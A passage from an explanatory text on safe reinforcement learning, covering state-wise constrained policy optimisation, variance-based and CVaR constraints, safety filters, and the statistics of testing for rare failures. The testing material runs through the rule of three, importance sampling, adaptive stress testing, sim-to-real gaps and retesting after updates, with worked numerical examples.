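SCPO had the lowest average cost on 12 of the 14 tasks. On two drone tasks, a method that corrects each unsafe action before the robot takes it did better. In the pillar tasks, an episode with any contact has a cost of at least 1, so the average cost is an upper bound on the share of episodes with contact. That share was at most 0.4% with one pillar and at most 26% with eight.

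Zhao and colleagues attribute SCPO's advantage to limiting the highest cost instead of the total. The experiments cannot confirm this, because every constrained method had a limit of zero. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so limiting either the expected total or the expected maximum to zero requires every step to have zero cost, and both constraints allow the same policies. SCPO's lower costs must therefore come from how it trains, perhaps because the charges for setting a new highest cost are a better signal than the total.

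### Adding the variance

A limit on the expected highest cost still allows rare episodes with a very high one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore add the variance. If the highest cost has mean μ and variance σ², their method (ASCPO) requires

μ + kσ² ≤ w

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. Cantelli's inequality, which Tangri and Calliess apply to total cost, gives the probability of exceeding the left-hand side. Setting the distance above the mean to kσ² gives

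P(highest cost > μ + kσ²) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²σ⁴) = 1 / (1 + k²σ²)

The guarantee weakens as the variance shrinks. With k = 10, the bound on the violation probability is 1% for a variance of 1, 50% for a variance of 0.01, and 99% for a variance of 0.0001. To get one confidence level for all policies, Zhao and colleagues assume the variance never falls below some positive number. This assumption excludes the safest policies, because a policy that never incurs a cost has a variance of zero.

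The constraint also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the cost is how far a robot enters a hazard, its standard deviation is 1 centimetre, and k = 10. In metres, kσ² is 0.001, so the mean must be 1 millimetre below the limit. In centimetres, kσ² is 10, so the mean must be 10 centimetres below the limit. A designer would have to rescale k with the unit. Tangri and Calliess avoid this problem because their constraint compares squared costs with squared costs.

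The version of ASCPO that Zhao and colleagues tested replaces several terms of the theoretical bound with hand-tuned constants and some worst cases with averages, so the theorem does not cover it.

They compared ASCPO with SCPO, with two methods that limit CVaR, and with eight others on 19 tasks, some of which had moving obstacles. In the tasks they show in detail, ASCPO generally brought costs near zero faster than SCPO did. On one drone task, however, another method had a lower cost per step during training, but its reward rose slowly and unsteadily. When they tested finished policies on four tasks, ASCPO had the lowest average cost and also had lower costs in its worst episodes. It needed less than 1% more computing resources.

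ASCPO had by far the highest overall score, but the score exaggerates differences between nearly safe policies. It averages three ratios that compare a policy with unconstrained training, one for reward and two for cost, and the cost ratios grow without bound as the policy's cost approaches zero. SCPO's cost reduction with one pillar, from 0.290 to 0.004, would by itself add about 24 points to a task's score, whereas doubling the reward would add a third of a point. The limit was again zero, so the experiments do not test whether ASCPO achieves a chosen violation probability.

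### Turning a total into thresholds for each step

The threshold in a state-wise constraint can change from step to step, as a speed limit might. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with such a threshold, a state-wise constraint that must hold with certainty can also express an almost-sure limit ℓ on total cost. The threshold is the remaining part of the limit, z, which becomes (z − c)/γ after a step with cost c, as in Sauté RL. A cost above z makes the next z negative, so the total stays within ℓ exactly when every cost is within its threshold.

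Take an episode of three steps with ℓ = 5 and γ = 0.5:

| Step | Threshold | Cost | Discounted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6 | 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| 3 | (6 − 4)/0.5 = 4 | 4 | 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 |

Every cost is within its threshold, and the total is exactly 5. A cost of 5 at the last step would exceed that step's threshold of 4 and raise the total to 5.25.

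The thresholds depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated, so a designer cannot fix them in advance. Suppose an undiscounted episode has two steps and a total cost limit of 5. The agent may incur all 5 at the first step or all 5 at the second. A fixed schedule that allows both needs a threshold of 5 at each step, which also allows a total of 10.

Wachi and colleagues prove a similar result for averages. A limit on each step's expected cost, set to the expected unspent budget, can express a limit on the expected total cost or on the expected number of unsafe steps. It can also replace a joint chance constraint through the union bound, though it is stricter. They consider algorithms for state-wise constraints promising, partly because they find such constraints easier to handle than limits on a total.

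The agent must still plan ahead after this conversion. A robot that has 2 units of budget left but must cross ground that will use up 3 is within its threshold now but will exceed it, like the car that can no longer stop. The feasible set must therefore be defined over states that include the unspent budget.

Strict limits on total cost can also work badly when every step has a cost. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on tasks in which an agent must reach a target at low cost. When every state had a cost, agents trained with Sauté RL or a method with a CVaR constraint became so cautious that in some cases they almost never reached the target. Constraints on expected cost worked substantially better. This fits the argument for limiting average cost when the cost is something like fuel, which every useful trip consumes.

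### Safety while the agent is still learning

SCPO and ASCPO aim to make the final policy safe, but their agents break the limits during training. Zhao and colleagues contrast such methods with those that keep every policy safe throughout training. Safety throughout training requires prior knowledge. Suppose an agent drives a car with two pedals and does not know which one is the brake. If it starts near a wall, no rule for choosing a pedal is safe for both possible pedal arrangements. Starting far from the wall helps only if the agent knows how far one press can move the car.

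One kind of prior knowledge is a model of how the system moves. A safety filter uses the model to check each action the policy proposes, and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. For example, if the car is 4 metres from the wall at speed 2, accelerating would leave it 1 metre away at speed 3, which is outside the feasible set. The filter would instead keep the speed at 2, leaving the car 2 metres away with a stopping distance of 1. The model can be a set of equations or a simulator in which the filter first tries the action. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the filter will let the car enter states from which it cannot stop.

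Other methods start from a policy known to be safe and extend the permitted region as they collect data. They may need a bound on how fast the cost can change from place to place. If the cost at one spot is 0.4, the limit is 1, and the cost changes by at most 0.2 per metre, every spot within 3 metres is safe to visit. The agent can then measure the cost there and extend the region again. According to Zhao and colleagues, this approach needs less prior knowledge than a filter but explores more cautiously.

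A filter can also prevent the policy from learning to be safe on its own. If the filter corrects every dangerous action, the agent never incurs a cost and has no reason to stop proposing such actions. *Learn With Imagination* (2023), which extends SCPO, addresses this by also constraining the violations that the proposed actions would have caused. The filter is meant to prevent all violations during training, and the finished policy runs without it.

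An agent that learns only from recorded data causes no harm during training, because it takes no actions. But if the data contain few violations, as in the problem that *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* studies, the agent has little evidence about where the feasible set ends or which actions to avoid.

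## Testing whether a policy fails rarely enough

Suppose the depot wants to know whether its trained delivery robot fails in at most one episode out of a million. The guarantees from training methods are seldom enough to establish this, so the direct test is to run the trained policy many times and count the failures.

### No failures in n episodes

If each episode independently fails with probability p, all n episodes succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about exp(−np) for small p. The largest p that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

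exp(−np) = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it gives 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on p after n episodes without a failure. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

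Showing that p is at most δ therefore takes 3/δ failure-free episodes, or 3 million for a δ of one in a million. At ten minutes per delivery, a single robot would need 57 years. The depot that wanted a 95% chance of a year without failures needed a δ of about 0.000005. Demonstrating that takes 600,000 failure-free deliveries, or 60 years at 10,000 deliveries a year.

A simulator is faster. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulated episodes of a commercial self-driving truck in about 26 hours, on a machine rented for $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 3 million episodes would take four and a half years on one machine and cost about $47,000, which a truck company can afford.

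A policy passes such a test reliably only if its failure probability p is far below δ. A policy with p = δ has a 5% chance of getting through 3/δ episodes without a failure. The chance rises to 74% at p = δ/10 and to 95% at about p = δ/58. A single failure raises the bound on p from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows one failure needs 4.7 million episodes. The tester has to fix the number of episodes and allowed failures beforehand, because extending a test until it passes gives unsafe policies extra chances to pass.

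Testing a limit on CVaR also requires a cap on the cost of an episode. Let p now be the probability that an episode has any cost at all. If no episode can cost more than 1,000, then 6,000 cost-free episodes show that p is at most 0.0005, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 10. Without a cap, no number of cost-free episodes can bound the CVaR. An almost-sure constraint requires p to be exactly zero, which no number of cost-free episodes can confirm.

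### Measuring the probability itself

An operator who wants to compare two policies needs an estimate of p, and that takes far more data than a bound. The natural estimate is the share of failed episodes. Each episode contributes a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. At p = 0.000001, that means 100 million episodes, which would take 150 machine-years in the truck simulator and cost about $1.6 million. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the case of p = 10⁻⁹, which takes 100 billion episodes.

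Testing takes many runs even for fairly unreliable machines. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

### Constraints that use more of the data

The same shortage of failures affects training, where an algorithm must estimate from each batch how far the policy is from its limit and in which direction to move. Tangri and Calliess compare three constraints as the permitted violation probability δ shrinks, with CVaR's tail fraction α set equal to δ. They use the relative variance, which is the square of the relative error. Here f is the probability that an episode has any cost at all, and N is the number of episodes in the batch:

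| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator | C above the cost limit | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | C above the VaR | 1/(αN) |
| Cantelli (mean and variance) | C above zero | 1/(fN) |

Suppose a policy uses half of its permitted risk and the batch has 1,000 episodes. At δ = 0.02, the indicator estimates the distance δ − p with a relative error of 31%. At δ = 0.0002, the error is more than three times the distance itself, so the algorithm can hardly determine whether the policy is safe. The Cantelli estimate does not deteriorate, because neither p nor α appears in the last row. Tangri and Calliess measured the same pattern on the small IcyLake grid. As δ fell, the relative variance grew for the first two constraints and stayed flat for the third.

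CVaR is a partial exception when costs have a maximum, because the tail excess can then shrink along with α. When it does, the constraint's value stays easy to estimate, but its gradient becomes harder to estimate.

The Cantelli estimate has an advantage only if costs are common. On the delivery robot's fast route, 99% of episodes cost nothing, so at δ = 0.02 the VaR is zero and CVaR draws on exactly the same episodes as the Cantelli estimate. Even common costs don't guarantee an advantage, because the constant in the rate can be huge. Suppose every ordinary episode costs 1 and one in 10,000 costs 150. Then f is 1, but the rare episodes supply about 70% of E[C²], and nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain none of them. In those batches the measured variance is zero, so the estimate looks stable even though it is wrong.

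The stable estimator quickly becomes more cautious as the permitted violation probability δ falls. The Cantelli constraint requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit at δ = 0.02 and 1,000 at one in a million, where 4.8 would be enough for a normal distribution. When Tangri and Calliess varied δ on IcyLake, the policies settled at violation probabilities between a quarter and half of those permitted, and using some of the remaining risk could have increased reward.

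### Making failures more common

Importance sampling gets more information from each simulated episode. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in simulation than in reality, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose a forklift is in the yard on 0.1% of trips, and the robot hits it on a tenth of those, so p = 0.0001. The tester simulates 1,000 trips and puts a forklift in half of them. A trip with a forklift is now 500 times as common as in reality, so its weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 trips end in a collision, and the estimate is

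50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

The relative error is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need some 526,000 trips to match it.

The weight w of an episode is its real probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling, called the proposal. The estimate of p is the average of wF, where F is the failure indicator. It is correct on average because the proposal's probability cancels, provided that the proposal can produce every failure that can really occur. The ideal proposal would generate only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single episode would give the exact answer, but constructing that proposal requires knowing p.

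Good proposals are hard to find for long episodes because the per-step weights multiply. A weight of 1.1 at each of 200 steps gives the whole episode a weight of about 190 million.

### A kind of failure that the sampler never proposes

Now suppose that a pallet falls off a shelf and hits the robot on another 0.03% of trips, so the true p is 0.0004. If the proposal contains no falling pallets, the estimate stays near 0.0001 and the computed error is still 14%. Running more simulations would make the tester more confident in this estimate, even though it is only a quarter of the true p.

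A proposal that includes pallets but makes them 100 times rarer than in reality is hardly better. Its estimate is correct on average, but 99.7% of tests with 1,000 trips contain no pallet and give an estimate of about 0.0001. In the rest, a single pallet with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that importance sampling can underestimate the probability of failure without any warning. In its example, a system fails if a standard normal disturbance is far enough above or below zero, and the tester samples only around the upper threshold. If the thresholds are 4 and −3, the lower failure is far more likely, and the estimate comes out about 43 times too low. The tester would draw a value below −3 only about once in 800 billion samples, so the data almost certainly won't show the mistake. The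 later version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), warns that two other popular techniques, the cross-entropy method and splitting, can also produce underestimates that go undetected.

Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier that may label safe disturbances as failures but never labels failures as safe, then estimate the probability that a disturbance is labeled a failure. The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that if a disturbance causes a failure, increasing any part of it will still cause one. This may not hold for falling pallets and forklifts.

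Testers can also draw some episodes from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the episodes are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the wild jumps. But in a test of 1,000 trips, the 100 ordinary ones have only a 3% chance of including a falling pallet, so adding them does little to help testers discover a kind of failure they have overlooked.

### Learning where the failures are

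Corso and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the proposal distribution as an adversary that observes the state and chooses the disturbances. At first, the worst few runs of each batch count as failures, and the threshold then rises until only real failures count. They tested the method on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The controller fails in about two of every 100,000 runs, when the pendulum falls to the left or to the right.

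With 50,000 simulated runs, a single learned proposal usually found only one direction. Its estimates averaged 51% below the true value but varied by only 2 percentage points between repetitions, so comparing repetitions would not have revealed the underestimate. When two proposals were used, each specialized in one direction, and the estimates averaged 4% below the true value.

The method did not scale well. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found that it underestimated the failure probability by 91% on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and on an F-16's ground-avoidance system. Their own method trains on a smoothed version of the failure indicator, so near misses also guide the search. On four problems with failure probabilities of 0.002% to 0.007%, its average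 errors were between −5% and +6%. The reference values came from 10 million ordinary runs per problem, which contained only about 200 to 660 failures, so they are uncertain by 4% to 7%. This check would not work for a failure probability of one in a billion, because 10 million runs would probably contain no failures.

Researchers now apply the same statistics to rare harmful outputs of language models, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

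### The likeliest failure and the total probability

An engineer who wants to repair a system may care more about how it fails than how often. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Its adversary receives a fixed reward for causing a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the most probable failure earns the highest total reward.

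They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. The team gave such cases to the developers.

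The 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate set of six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version had near collisions in 0.017%. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they don't prove safety.

Even if we knew the exact probability of the most likely failure, we would not know the total probability of failure. One failure sequence with a probability of 10⁻⁸ adds much less to that total than a million different sequences with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, which together add 0.1%.

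Warner and colleagues applied stress testing to the commercial truck. In their scenario another vehicle cuts in front, and the adversary distorts the truck's perception of where that vehicle is. The 2,000 ordinary runs contained no collisions, so by the rule of three the collision rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, but the collisions all followed one pattern and needed improbable distortions. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous distortions, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These were more varied and much more probable, and in four of them the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Neither method's collision rate estimates how often the truck would crash on a road.

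### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated test measures the failure probability in the simulator, which may differ from the real one. In the earlier example of a drone beside a wall, wind moves the drone by a normally distributed distance. If the standard deviation in the simulator is 10 cm, a drone that hovers 47.5 cm from the wall hits it with probability one in a million per step. Few engineers know the wind's effect to within 20%, and if the real standard deviation is 12 cm, the probability is about 37 in a million.

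An event missing from the simulator can cause a larger error. If the real floor is wet on one trip in 10,000 and the robot crashes on half of those trips, the real failure probability is at least 50 times the limit of one in a million, even if the simulated robot never crashes. In practice, the wheeled robot trained under a CVaR limit collided almost five times as often in physical trials as in simulated ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes the general point that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but does not remove systematic modelling errors.

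To turn a simulated result into a claim about reality, the tester has to add an allowance for this gap. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), some methods assume the gap's size and others measure it with paired trials, which start from the same position in simulation and in reality. A cautious assumption makes the final bound looser. Measurement can require as many real trials as testing the robot without a simulator. By the rule of three, showing that the robot fails in reality but succeeds in simulation in at most one trial out of a million takes 3 million real trials without such a case.

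Assumptions about the system can reduce that number, but some assumption is necessary. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that if the model's error can vary in any way between the measured points, a method that is never wrong must either decline to certify a plan or return arbitrarily wide bounds. The paper's method assumes a limit on how fast the error can change, and its certificates can fail if that limit is wrong.

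### After the test

A test covers one policy in one environment. If the depot buys a second forklift or the policy is retrained, the old episodes no longer represent the new trips. Suppose an update changes the robot's behaviour in only one episode out of 10,000. The old test does not cover the new behaviour, and if that behaviour always leads to failure, the new failure probability is 100 times the limit of one in a million.

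Every update therefore needs its own test, but the more policies are tested, the more likely it is that at least one passes by chance. If the depot tests 20 policies exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) handles an unlimited series of updates by giving each test a smaller permitted chance of error than the last, so that the sum stays finite. For example, the first test could allow 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, for a total of at most 5%. With a limit of one in a million, the first test needs about 3.7 million clean episodes, and each later test needs about 0.7 million more than the one before.
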